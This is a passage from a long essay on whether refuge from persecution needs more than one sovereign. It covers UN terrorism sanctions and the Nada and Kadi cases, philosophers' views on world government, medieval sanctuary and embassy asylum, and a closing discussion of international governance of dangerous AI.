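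The Council did not define terrorism, and this creates a larger risk. Orsa, which has already changed its charge against Ines once, could now accuse her of supporting terrorists. Velm's judges could reject that accusation. If they accepted it, she could lose refugee status, because the Council declared terrorism contrary to the purposes of the United Nations, and acts contrary to those purposes are a ground for exclusion under Article 1F of the Refugee Convention.

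The screening request added little legally to the exclusions already in the Refugee Convention, but it had more effect on politics. An early article in Forced Migration Review welcomed the resolution's reference to human rights but argued that the resolution reinforced an impression of asylum as a refuge for terrorists. The article also linked the resolution to a wave of restrictive national laws. Governments already wanted such laws after the attacks, so it is hard to measure how much the resolution contributed.

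The Council partly corrected the omission in 2005, when it referred to the right to seek asylum and to non-refoulement in Resolution 1624, on incitement to terrorism. UNHCR noted that no earlier Council resolution on terrorism had done so explicitly. The references restated law that states had already accepted, but they gave refugees no one to appeal to if a host state ignored it.

### How a name gets on the sanctions list

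Under Resolution 1373, each state decides who counts as a terrorist. The Council also keeps a list of named people whom every state must treat as dangerous. The list began in 1999 with sanctions against the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan, and soon covered al-Qaida and its associates. The Council added ISIL, also known as Islamic State, to the list's title in 2015. A committee with one representative from each of the fifteen Council members runs the list. Adding a name takes four steps.

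1. A government proposes the name. It sends the committee a statement of its case, which must connect the person with al-Qaida or ISIL.
2. The other members read the statement. They may never see the intelligence behind it, and the person has no hearing.
3. If no member objects within a fixed period, now normally ten working days, the person is on the list. Nobody has to have convicted or even charged him.
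4. The UN tells the governments concerned and publishes a summary of the reasons, a practice that began only in 2008. The person often learns of the listing when his bank stops his card.

On 26 March 2026 the committee added a man to its sanctions list, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026). Listing brings an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. States must block the listed person's money and stop anyone from giving him more, although he can apply to use some of the blocked money for food, rent and lawyers.

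The travel ban forbids all states to let him enter or pass through. A state may always admit its own citizens, though this would not help Ines, and the committee can allow a particular journey. At Évian each government decided for itself, but a single decision by the committee can bar a person from every foreign country, and no government may lawfully decide otherwise.

A suspect who knew he was about to be listed could move his money first, and a government that revealed its evidence might expose an informer. These are real reasons for secrecy, but neither justifies denying the suspect a fair hearing after he is listed.

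### Youssef Nada in Campione

Youssef Nada, a businessman born in Egypt in 1931, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres in Switzerland, on Lake Lugano (*Nada Grand Chamber Judgment*, 2012). In November 2001 the Security Council committee put him on its list because of suspected financial ties to al-Qaida, which he denied. The United States had proposed his name, according to The Local's *Bern violated Youssef Nada's rights* (2012).

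Nada was a citizen of both Italy and Egypt, so Italy was free to admit him. But to reach the rest of Italy he had to cross Switzerland, which the travel ban forbade. From late 2003 the Swiss authorities enforced the ban strictly, and Nada, who was in his seventies, could rarely leave the enclave to see doctors, relatives or friends. His Egyptian nationality did not help him, and in 2008 a military court in Egypt sentenced him in his absence to ten years in prison for his part in the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement.

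Swiss prosecutors investigated him for more than three years and closed the case in May 2005 because they could not substantiate the accusations, but he stayed on the list. In 2007 Switzerland's highest court held that Article 103 required it to apply the sanctions whatever it thought of them. The committee removed his name in September 2009. Monckton Chambers' *Implementation of UN Sanctions must respect human rights* (2012), a statement from his barrister's chambers, says that in all this time nobody made a specific allegation that he could challenge at a hearing.

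In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Switzerland had violated Nada's right to private and family life and had given him no effective remedy. Northeastern University School of Law's *In Nada v Switzerland ECHR finds Swiss implementation of UN counter-terror sanctions* (2012) quotes the judges' view that he had spent at least six years unable to leave a "very confined area". The judges rejected his claim that this amounted to detention.

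Switzerland argued that the Council had left it no choice. The judges answered that Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the ban and should have considered his age, his health and the position of the enclave. Swiss officials had also waited more than four years after the case closed, until September 2009, to tell the committee that their prosecutors had found nothing.

This reasoning helped Nada, but it left a larger question open. Because the judges found that Switzerland could have obeyed the sanctions and still treated him better, they did not have to decide whether the Council's orders outrank human rights. Their ruling therefore does not settle cases in which a Council order leaves a state no discretion. It also came three years after he was removed from the list.

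### Kadi and the European Union's courts

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, brought the conflict before the courts more directly. The committee listed him in October 2001, and within days the European Union froze his assets by adding his name to its own regulations. He asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation that named him. The lower court refused in 2005, holding that it could review the Security Council's decisions only against the few rules that bind even the Council, such as the ban on torture. It found no breach of those rules.

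On 3 September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice reversed that decision. It held that EU laws must respect basic rights even if they carry out a UN decision, but it did not claim any power over the Security Council. It also held that the EU had frozen Kadi's property without telling him what the evidence was or giving him a chance to answer it. The Court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its mistake.

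The EU obtained a short summary of reasons from the committee, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and kept him on its own list. The lower court annulled this second decision in September 2010, because Kadi could not defend himself against a few general allegations made without evidence. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in July 2013, after the committee had removed him from the UN list.

Supporters of the sanctions had a serious objection to these judgments. If every regional court could test Council decisions against its own law, a list that needed every country's cooperation would not be enforced everywhere, and money could move to wherever judges reviewed listings most strictly. The Court answered that the EU could comply with the Charter and still give people a hearing. This would have been easier if the governments that proposed names had been willing to share their evidence.

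### The Ombudsperson

At first, a person who wanted to be removed from the list had to persuade a government to take up his case. The Council then changed the procedure three times.

| Period | Who handled a request | What removal required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until 2006 | The person's own government | Agreement of all fifteen committee members |
| From December 2006 | A UN office, the focal point, that forwarded requests | Agreement of all fifteen |
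| From December 2009 | An Ombudsperson who investigated and reported | Agreement of all fifteen |
| From June 2011 | An Ombudsperson who also makes a recommendation | If she recommends removal, it follows unless all fifteen object or the Council itself takes over the case |

Before the 2011 change, the country that had proposed a name could keep it on the list by objecting on its own. Now that country must persuade all fourteen other members to keep the name or take the dispute to the full Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

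Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, became the first Ombudsperson in 2010. She asked governments for information, met petitioners, told them what she could of the case against them and put their answers to the committee. She tested whether there was still a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the person on the list. A man who had broken with al-Qaida could therefore come off the list even if his original listing had been correct.

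But the Ombudsperson cannot force a government to produce evidence and cannot show a petitioner secret material. Her office is also weaker than a court because the committee makes the decision. The post can also be vacant, and a legal officer had to report on the office's work for the six months to February 2018 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, *Update of the Office of the Ombudsperson*, 2018).

By 16 December 2021, the Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 99 petitions and sent the committee 93 full reports (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021). By 26 September 2024, it had accepted 111 petitions (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). Most petitions decided so far have ended in removal from the sanctions list. The committee removed another name on 9 June 2025, after the Ombudsperson had reported on it (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee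 Removes One Entry*, 2025).

This success rate suggests that many names should have come off the list earlier. It does not show that most listings are wrong, since people with good cases are more likely to petition. Outsiders cannot judge the refusals, because the office never publishes the names of people whose petitions fail.

### Whether the Council would have acted alone

Governments had complained about the list before any court ruled against it. Leaders at the UN's 2005 summit asked for fair and clear procedures, and several European governments, including Sweden and Switzerland, proposed reforms. The Council created the focal point in 2006, when the only important EU judgment so far had gone in the Council's favour. The Council would therefore probably have offered some remedy even if it had never lost in court, though Kadi's appeal was already under way.

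The Council introduced stronger remedies after defeats in court. It created the Ombudsperson fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment, in a resolution that acknowledged legal challenges to the sanctions. In September 2010 the EU's lower court found that even the new office did not give people effective judicial protection, and nine months later the Council strengthened it. The Council also faced political pressure at the national level. In 2010 the Swiss parliament voted to stop applying the sanctions to some people who had been on the list for years without a trial or an independent appeal.

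In June 2011, on the day it strengthened the Ombudsperson, the Council also moved the Taliban to a separate list that she does not review. People on that list, and on the Council's other sanctions lists, must use the focal point instead. If the Council had become convinced on principle that listed people deserve an independent review, one would expect it to have extended the same review to all of them. The Taliban may have been treated differently for another reason, since diplomats wanted to use removal from the list in peace talks.

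On this evidence, without pressure from the EU's judges, the Council would probably have kept the focal point and made no further reforms for years. Those judges could press the Council because they were independent of it and because the sanctions depended on European banks obeying European law. Judges whom the Council appointed and could overrule would have lacked that leverage.

### Interviews outside Iraq

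The Council once made helping people leave a country part of its own enforcement. By 2002 weapons inspectors had not worked in Iraq for four years, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*. On 8 November the Council ordered Iraq to let them return and interview anyone they wanted in private. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* allowed the inspectors to hold interviews "inside or outside of Iraq" and to help the people they interviewed leave with their families.

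A scientist in Baghdad had good reasons to keep quiet. The secret police could punish him after the inspectors went home, or punish his children if he left them behind and spoke abroad. The inspectors had seen that a defection could lead to disclosures. After Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq released a large store of documents about them. Kamel accepted a promise of pardon and returned the following February, and gunmen killed him within days.

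Resolution 1441 required Iraq to let people leave, but no country had to admit them or give them lawful status afterwards. The resolution also didn't settle how many of their relatives could leave, which mattered because the police in Iraq could threaten a brother or cousin who stayed behind.

Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, disliked the idea of running a defection agency and would not take anyone out of Iraq against their will. On 7 March 2003 he told the Council that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted its terms. Fear of the government may explain the refusals, though some people may only have been afraid of looking disloyal. Blix said that interviews abroad might protect people better from pressure and that he would soon ask for some. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March and the American-led invasion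 began two days later, before anyone had travelled abroad for an interview.

American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion, so Iraqi scientists who had denied having any were telling the truth on that point. Their denials might have been more credible if they and their families had been somewhere safe, but safety abroad would not have guaranteed that anyone listened. Kamel told inspectors in Jordan in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, and the governments that later prepared for war did not rely on that part of his account.

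## Whether refuge needs more than one sovereign

Hussein Kamel was beyond Saddam Hussein's power in Jordan, but not once he returned to Iraq. If one government had ruled both countries, driving to Amman would not have made him safer. This suggests an argument that refuge needs more than one sovereign.

1. Refuge requires a place beyond the persecutor's effective power.
2. A world state's power would reach every place on earth.
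3. So nobody whom the world state persecuted could find refuge.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies only to people whom the world state itself persecutes. People persecuted by anyone else could still find refuge under one sovereign, as the Roman slave did, and a single worldwide police force might protect them better than some 200 separate ones do now.

The second premise is also open to doubt. A government may claim a mountain village that its officials never visit. It may also consist of several bodies that cannot give each other orders, so a person in trouble with one could be safe with another.

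### Gibbon's prison

The best-known version of the argument is in *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire*, from Gibbon's history of Rome's decline (1776). Gibbon wrote that an enemy of a European king of his own time could slip over a nearby border and find safety, a new livelihood and the freedom to complain. A Roman emperor's enemy had no such border to cross, so the world became "a safe and dreary prison" for him, where "safe" means secure against escape.

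Gibbon knew that Rome did not rule the whole world. Beyond its frontiers, he writes, lay the ocean, deserts, hostile tribes whose language the fugitive could not speak, and dependent kings who would gladly give him up to win the emperor's protection. In a note he mentions a Roman knight who tried to reach Parthia, Rome's great rival in the east, during the reign of Tiberius. Soldiers caught the man at the straits of Sicily, but Tiberius thought the danger so slight that he did not punish him. So Gibbon's Romans had other rulers to run to, but they could reach none who was both willing and strong enough to keep them.

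Gibbon also thought that a divided Europe made tyrants behave better, because a king was restrained by the example of his equals, the advice of his allies and fear of his enemies. Liberty Fund's *Edward Gibbon gloomily observed that in a unified empire like the Roman* connects this with the economic historian E. L. Jones's argument that free institutions grew in Europe because rival states had to compete for workers and capital. That pressure protects people whom a ruler wants to keep, so it did nothing for the Jews of Vienna in 1938, whom Germany wanted to leave.

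### Kant's despotism and Rawls's use of it

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant opposed a universal monarchy for a different reason, arguing in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws lose force as a government's territory grows. He thought a monarchy over the whole earth would be a "soulless despotism" that stifled whatever was good in people and then collapsed into anarchy. He preferred separate states, even though they might fight, and hoped that competition and trade would eventually keep them at peace.

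Kant does not discuss fugitives in this passage, and his prediction does not fit well with Gibbon's. If a world government's laws had no force far from the capital, its enemies could hide there. But Kant was writing when orders travelled by horse and ship. Some governments now rule more than a billion people fairly effectively, so distance alone would probably not bring down a world state. The roads, records and cameras that held it together would also help it find fugitives.

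The American political philosopher John Rawls adopted Kant's view in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), writing that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions kept fighting for their freedom. He also criticized the present order, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* quotes his description of its "extreme injustices, crippling poverty, and inequalities". The entry adds that most liberals who reject world government still want international institutions that limit what states may do.

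Kant may have opposed a world state less firmly than Rawls assumed. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, disputes the standard reading that Kant rejected a world federation as dangerous, unrealistic and incoherent. Ulas (2021), in *Institutionalising Kant's political philosophy*, points out that Kant's warnings concern a single unitary state, and that the essay containing them also calls a world republic correct in theory. A federation that left most power with its members would escape much of Kant's criticism. Whether people could still find refuge within it would depend on which powers it kept.

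### Arendt's right to have rights

In *The Decline of the Nation-State*, Hannah Arendt argues that human rights failed people who had lost every government's protection, just when they had nothing else to rely on. They still had their lives and sometimes their freedom of speech, but only through charity, and nothing they thought or did affected how anyone treated them. She concludes that people need a more basic "right to have rights", meaning the right to belong to some organised community that judges its members by what they do and say.

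She thought this loss had become possible because states had divided up the whole earth. In earlier centuries, a person whose community expelled him could find another or settle where no state ruled. By the 1930s, a person who lost his place in one state had lost it everywhere. On this view, separate states already formed a single closed system for anyone they all refused.

Arendt doubted that humanity as a whole could guarantee everyone's membership, and did not think a world government would solve the problem. Such a government might define right as whatever was good for mankind, and could then decide by democratic vote that mankind would be better off without some of its members. Elsewhere she called for a new law with authority over all of humanity but strictly limited power. Lamey, in *A Liberal theory of asylum*, finds these remarks too brief to assess. A sovereign body enforcing that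 law might fail people as states do, but it is hard to see how a body without sovereignty would make states obey.

A national majority can also vote to destroy a minority, so Arendt's fear applies to national governments as well as to a world government. But under a world government, there would be no foreign country to take in the minority's members and no foreign army to stop the killing.

### A just world state

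Nobody would need refuge from a world state that treated people justly. Rawls made a similar claim about separate states. He thought that persecution and the other main causes of forced migration would disappear in a world of liberal and decent peoples. Either ideal makes refuge unnecessary if everyone lives up to it, so it is more useful to compare what happens to people when each one fails.

Gibbon's Rome shows how quickly a good government can decay. He thought the human race had been happiest between the death of the emperor Domitian in 96 and the accession of Commodus in 180, but he wrote that this happiness "depended on the character of a single man". Rome had been a tyranny for most of the previous eight decades under the same constitution, and the senate and the laws could not correct a bad emperor. Gibbon's sources were mostly senators, who suffered more from bad emperors than farmers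 in Gaul did, so he probably exaggerates both the misery and the happiness.

Good rulers can also persecute people without thinking of it as persecution. In about the year 112, during Gibbon's happy period, the governor Pliny wrote to the emperor Trajan about Christians in what is now northern Turkey. He had ordered the execution of those who repeatedly refused to give up their faith. Trajan replied that Pliny should not hunt for Christians, but approved of punishing those who were convicted and would not worship the gods. Both men believed they were being moderate, but a Christian in that province would still have wanted somewhere to go outside the empire.

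Keeping many sovereigns is a kind of insurance against persecution, but it can do more harm than good. Let *p* be the chance that a person's government persecutes her in a world of many states, and *r* the chance that she then finds refuge abroad. Her chance of suffering persecution without refuge is *p*(1 − *r*). A world state would leave her no refuge abroad, so if it would persecute her with probability *q*, she would be safer under it only if *q* were less than *p*(1 − *r*).

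| Chance of finding refuge abroad | A world state is safer if it persecutes |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | less than 90% as often as separate states do |
| 50% | less than half as often |
| 90% | less than a tenth as often |

The insurance is valuable only while states admit refugees, so states that close their borders weaken the argument for having separate states. The calculation leaves out how long a persecution lasts. It could last longer under a world state because there would be no foreign armies to end it, as they ended Nazi rule in 1945. The calculation also leaves out war, which is a reason to favour a world state if a single government could prevent it.

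Some philosophers would object to a world state even if *q* were zero. Republicans in the philosophical sense hold that people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if he never uses it. Peruniak, in *A Republican Theory of Political Asylum*, contrasts a merciless dictator with an equally powerful ruler who happens to be kind. The kind ruler's subjects live much better, but they still depend on his good nature. This objection would apply to any world state that its citizens could not control. Peruniak applies the same argument to asylum, since refugees control neither their admission nor their return, and may only have exchanged one master for another. Ines escapes that position when she can contest Velm's decisions in its courts, and more fully when she becomes a citizen.

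### Whether states create the refugees they rescue

A second objection is that refugees exist only because the world is divided into states. The political scientist Emma Haddad makes this case in *The Refugee in International Society* (2008). The state system is supposed to place every person under one government with a territory. When a government drives people out or fails to protect them, no other state is responsible for them. Haddad concludes that refugees are a normal product of the system and will keep appearing as long as it lasts.

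Arendt makes the argument from history. The peace treaties after the First World War created new states for some peoples of eastern Europe and left others as minorities in them. According to Arendt, about 30 per cent of the roughly 100 million people there were officially minorities. A state that saw itself as belonging to one nation had a reason to get rid of everyone else. Governments also began to cancel citizenship. France took it from some naturalised citizens of enemy origin in 1915, Belgium passed a law against disloyal naturalised citizens in 1922, and fascist Italy and Nazi Germany went much further.

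Haddad and Arendt are right about one of the two wrongs that refugees suffer. Hassan Al Kontar spent months in an airport because every country could treat him as another country's responsibility. A world state could end that by making everyone a citizen wherever they went. But Orsa's prosecution of Ines, an example of the other wrong, required only a government that disliked criticism, and an empire without foreign neighbours could do the same. Dividing the world into states does cause some persecution, because governments often suspect minorities of serving an enemy across the border. A world state would have no foreign enemies, though it could still suspect minorities of wanting to secede.

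### The Kantian case for a world federation

Ulas regards the asylum seeker's position as a reason for world government. The argument starts from Kant's rule, which Benhabib also uses, against turning a stranger away when this would cause his destruction. In a draft, Kant gives the example of a ship seeking shelter from a storm. The people on the coast may not drive the ship back out to sea. Some scholars deny that Kant meant this as an enforceable right, and Ulas accepts that the evidence is not conclusive.

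Suppose Velm thinks Ines can safely return to Orsa, and she thinks Orsa will imprison or kill her. Each is judging their own case. Kant held that people in such a dispute need a common authority, which is why individuals must leave the state of nature and live under law. A voluntary league of states would not be enough, because Ines would be bound by its court's decisions without having a vote in the league, while Velm could leave if the court ruled for her. Ulas concludes that both states and individuals should be subject to a federal world government on this matter.

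The proposal is more modest than "world government" suggests. The federation could let its members decide almost everything else, keep their own citizenships and refuse people who were not in danger. Ines would gain a court-enforced right of entry, which the drafters of 1948 refused to grant.

But the proposal assumes that her persecutor is a member of the federation and that the federation is honest. If the federal government itself wanted Ines, the officers who could make Velm admit her could also make Velm surrender her, as American marshals did in the northern states in the 1850s. A constitution could forbid this, but someone would have to be able to stop federal officers who ignored it.

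### Asylum as a repair

Other philosophers accept that the state system causes injustice and treat asylum as part of the remedy. Joseph Carens and David Owen have argued that people who build an institution should foresee how it will fail and provide for its victims. Gillian Brock develops the idea in *Justice for People on the Move* (2020). She thinks a state has a right to rule only if it respects its own citizens' human rights, belongs to a legitimate system of states, and does its share to keep that system legitimate. Asylum is one of her main examples of doing that share, because it gives people wronged by their own states membership in a new one.

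On this view, Velm owes Ines protection even though it did not harm her, because its own authority comes from a system that left her under Orsa's. This explains the duty better than generosity does. But it does not show that the world should have separate states, since a supporter of world government can reply that replacing a faulty system would be better than continuing to repair it.

The reply would succeed if a world state could correct its own persecutions at least as well as other states now correct Orsa's. Its courts, elections and newspapers might do so, as they do in the better democracies. But a government that persecutes people often takes control of those institutions first. Orsa's judge owes his job to the government, but the government's power to appoint judges at home gives it no control over the judges in Velm.

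States could also improve the repair without a world state. Lamey points to West Germany, whose 1949 constitution promised asylum to politically persecuted people. Almost 900,000 people applied between 1990 and 1992, most of them, in his account, looking for better living standards. Germany then amended its constitution to make asylum hard to reach. Lamey proposes that states guarantee asylum seekers a fair procedure instead of a place in a particular country. This could happen outside the state's territory, so a state under pressure would have less reason to abandon it. The proposal would help Ines against a careless host, but some state would still have to be willing to take her.

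### Refugees who never leave home

The American political theorist Andrew Shacknove argues that people can be refugees without leaving their own country. In *Who Is a Refugee?* (1985), he starts from the bond between a state and its citizens, who give it loyalty in return for protection. The bond breaks when the state no longer meets their basic needs for safety and subsistence. Persecution is one way of breaking it, and people may then cross a border, but someone can be a refugee without either. He counts people as refugees if their state does not protect their basic needs, if their only remaining hope is help from abroad, and if foreign help can reach them.

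If Shacknove is right, the argument's first premise may be too strict, because a person could find safety without going to a place under another government. His definition has a good moral basis, because if the same army is hunting two brothers, the one who got over the border may be in less danger than the one who broke his leg on the way.

Lawyers who defend the border requirement usually reply that it reflects what other states can do. Velm can protect Ines on its own soil without asking Orsa's permission, but to protect her brother in Orsa it would have to persuade or fight Orsa's government. Shacknove largely allows for this, because he counts people as refugees only if foreign help can reach them, so the disagreement is mostly about how often help can reach people who are still in their own country.

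Northern Iraq is the best example for his argument. In the spring of 1991, after an uprising failed, well over a million Kurds fled from Saddam Hussein's army towards Iran and Turkey. Turkey kept most of them out. American, British and French troops then set up a protected zone inside Iraq, and most of the people stranded at the Turkish border went home within a few months. They were still in their own country, but their government could not reach them because foreign aircraft patrolled the area for the next twelve years.

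Weak outside protection can fail, as it did at Srebrenica. The Security Council declared the Bosnian town a safe area in 1993 and sent a small force of peacekeepers. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took the town and killed about 8,000 men and boys.

In both places, people's safety depended on armed outsiders whom the persecutor did not command. Shacknove's definition also depends on outsiders, since it requires that refugees be able to get help from abroad. It therefore gives good reason to think that people can find refuge without crossing a border. But if a world state were the persecutor, there would be no other country to send help.

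### Refuge where nobody governed

Some people have found refuge outside any state. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the American political scientist James C. Scott argues that many of the hill peoples of mainland South-East Asia descend from people who fled the taxes, forced labour and wars of the lowland kingdoms. They could stay free because an army marching uphill soon ran out of food. Other scholars think Scott overstates how many of them were fugitives, and he says his account no longer applies after about 1950, when states had roads and aircraft.

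In Jamaica, people who had escaped slavery, known as the Maroons, formed communities in the mountains and fought the British colonial government for decades. In 1739 Britain recognised their freedom and land by treaty. In return, the Maroons promised to send back anyone who escaped slavery after that. They had become an authority the colonial government could bargain with, and people still on the plantations lost the mountains as a refuge.

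Both cases count against the idea that refuge needs a second sovereign, because a gap in the first sovereign's power was enough to provide it. A world state with modern technology would probably leave few such gaps, and people living in them would have no lawful status.

### Church sanctuary in medieval England

A fugitive in medieval England could run to any parish church and stay there for up to 40 days. The king's officers could guard the door but not drag him out. If he confessed to the coroner, a royal official, he could swear to leave the kingdom for ever. The coroner named a port, and the man walked there along the highway carrying a cross. If he left the road, anyone could treat him as an outlaw. Most of these men were thieves or killers, so the practice saved many people who would not be called refugees.

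Church sanctuary worked because the Church had its own courts and punishments, and a king who ignored them risked a quarrel with the bishops and the pope. In 1232 Henry III turned against his chief minister, Hubert de Burgh, whose pursuers pulled him out of a chapel in Essex. The bishop of London objected, and the king had to return him to the chapel. Royal officers then surrounded it until he gave himself up, since the Church could forbid them to enter but could not feed him during the siege or get him away.

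The historian Shannon McSheffrey has shown that kings actively supported sanctuary, since some of the most important sanctuaries relied on royal grants and mercy suited a Christian king. That support was least reliable when the fugitive was the king's enemy. In 1486 Henry VII's men seized the rebel Humphrey Stafford from a sanctuary at Culham, near Oxford. The royal judges ruled that the sanctuary could not protect a traitor, and he was hanged.

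Sanctuary declined further as the two authorities merged. In 1531 Parliament stopped sending these fugitives abroad, complaining, among other things, that they were teaching archery to foreigners. In 1534 it recognised Henry VIII as head of the Church in England, and in 1540 it closed most of the remaining sanctuaries and excluded the worst crimes from the rest. Judges had been narrowing the privilege before the break with Rome, so the merger was not the only cause, but it left bishops in England with no authority above the king to appeal to.

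Most people who took sanctuary used it to leave the country. A man who left by Dover was safe from the king because the king's officers could not follow him into France. English sanctuary therefore depended on two authorities that limited royal power, first the Church and then a foreign ruler.

### Asylum in an embassy

An embassy is on the host country's territory, but diplomatic law bars the local police from entering without permission. A person who gets inside can therefore be protected from arrest by his own government while still in its capital.

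Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, the leader of a banned Peruvian party, entered Colombia's embassy in Lima on 3 January 1949. Peru wanted to try him for a military rebellion the previous October. Colombia granted him asylum and asked Peru to let him leave the country. Peru refused, and the two governments took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. In November 1950 the Court held that Colombia could not decide alone that his offence was political, and that Peru did not have to let him leave. In June 1951 it added that his asylum should have ended, but that Colombia was not obliged to hand him over. Without safe passage out of Peru, he lived in the embassy until the two governments reached an agreement in 1954.

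Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks, went into Ecuador's embassy in London in June 2012. British courts had approved his extradition to Sweden for questioning about alleged sexual offences, and he said he feared that Sweden would send him on to the United States, whose secret documents WikiLeaks had published. Ecuador gave him asylum that August, but withdrew it in April 2019, under a new president, and invited the British police in. He then spent five years in a British prison, until a plea agreement with the United States let him go home.

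For almost seven years in the Assange case, Britain obeyed the rule against entering an embassy, although it could easily have forced its way in. Ecuador broke the same rule in April 2024, when its police stormed the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest Jorge Glas, a former vice-president to whom Mexico had just granted asylum. Mexico cut diplomatic relations and took Ecuador to the International Court of Justice, but Glas went to prison.

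Embassy asylum needs a second state even though the fugitive never reaches its territory. The ambassador can refuse to let the police in because he answers to another government, and the local government usually respects the refusal because it has its own embassies to protect. If Peru and Colombia had been provinces of one state, Colombia's embassy in Lima would have been a government office that Peru's police could have obtained an order to search.

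### Several states or several authorities

Refuge does not always need a second state. A bishop without an army once made a king return a prisoner, and people who ran to the hills had no ruler to protect them. But in every case where someone protected a fugitive, the protector could refuse to give him up and did not take orders from the pursuer.

That sets a demanding test for institutions inside a single state. A judge passes only if the government can neither replace her when she rules against it nor ignore her ruling. The Security Council's Ombudsperson fails because the Council can take over a case. A province passes if the central government has no lawful power to remove a person from it and could not easily do so by force.

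Suppose Orsa and Velm joined a world federation whose constitution let each province make the final decision on whether to hand someone over to the federal government. Ines could then be safe in Velm even from the federation. But sovereignty includes the authority to decide who is handed over, so Velm would still be sovereign in that respect. The federation would be a world state for trade or defence, but several authorities would still decide whom to hand over.

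So refuge from a government requires another authority that has the final decision on whether to surrender the person, and separate states are only one way of providing it. They are the most dependable way so far, because a state usually has its own army, taxes and courts to defend a refusal. Velm can also give Ines a shop, a residence permit and eventually a passport, while an embassy can offer her little more than a room.

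An authority that can refuse to hand Ines over can normally also refuse to let her in. Bishops took in fugitives because Church law required it, but Velm has no such duty until she reaches its border. The independence that would protect her from Orsa could therefore leave her stranded outside Velm.

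## Whether refuge could survive a single authority over dangerous AI

Velm's refusal to hand Ines over does not make people in other countries less safe. Some philosophers and AI researchers think dangerous AI is different, because one country that failed to control it could bring disaster on all the others. If they are right, the world may need a single authority over this one danger, with no country outside its reach. Such an authority might protect almost everyone and still leave its enemies with nowhere to flee.

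### The argument against exempt territory

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A few people would destroy a city even at the cost of their own lives, and the threat of punishment would not stop them. Governments would have to catch these people before they acted.

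Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world first acquires far stronger policing and global governance. If so, he argues, it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to go without the necessary controls. He compares a state that refuses them because it values its citizens' privacy to a failed state that gives a safe haven to pirates and terrorists.

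To use invented figures, if each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 99 per cent chance of preventing such a disaster on its territory in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only 14 per cent. It would rise to 82 per cent if each had a 99.9 per cent chance, and to 98 per cent at 99.99 per cent. A refugee at Évian needed only one of 32 governments to act differently from the rest, but here one such government is enough for a catastrophe. Accepting Bostrom's argument would therefore mean giving up, at least on this subject, the variety among states that gives a fugitive a chance.

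Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question and says that it supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle the gravest disputes between states. He also admits that a world government would be a "single point of failure", and that constant surveillance could keep people with unpopular beliefs from "finding refuge in anonymity". The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

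AI does not yet fit the example of the glass and the battery, because training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips. An authority could therefore watch the chips and leave most people alone. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years. The paper concludes that an authority would also have to stop some research. To do that, it would have to control people as well as machines, and some of those people may flee.

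### What exists in late 2026

No single authority over dangerous AI exists, and current talks are about much less. On 23 November 2026, António Guterres closed a summit in Barbados by asking governments to agree within a year on a common framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules (Mediafax, *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*). Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks it is too late to ask for a pause but that new institutions could set standards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026).

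The United States and China, which lead in AI, have agreed on little. President Trump told the UN in September that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that Trump and President Xi Jinping ended their Washington summit that week without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did set up a dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect it to lead to comprehensive rules. In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement contains that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human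 control of military SI*.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that several American technology executives signed an agreement in September that relies mainly on self-regulation. Leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have asked for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. The agreement does not oblige any government to arrest or surrender anyone.

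### Three designs for an authority

A future authority over AI could take at least three forms, which differ in what happens to a suspect who crosses a border.

| Design | Who arrests and tries the suspect | Who decides on surrender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited treaty: states ban a few activities and admit inspectors | The state where the suspect is | That state |
| Surrender treaty: states also promise to deliver anyone the authority accuses | A state makes the arrest and the authority's court holds the trial | The authority |
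| World government | The authority's own police and courts | Nobody, because the authority already controls the territory |

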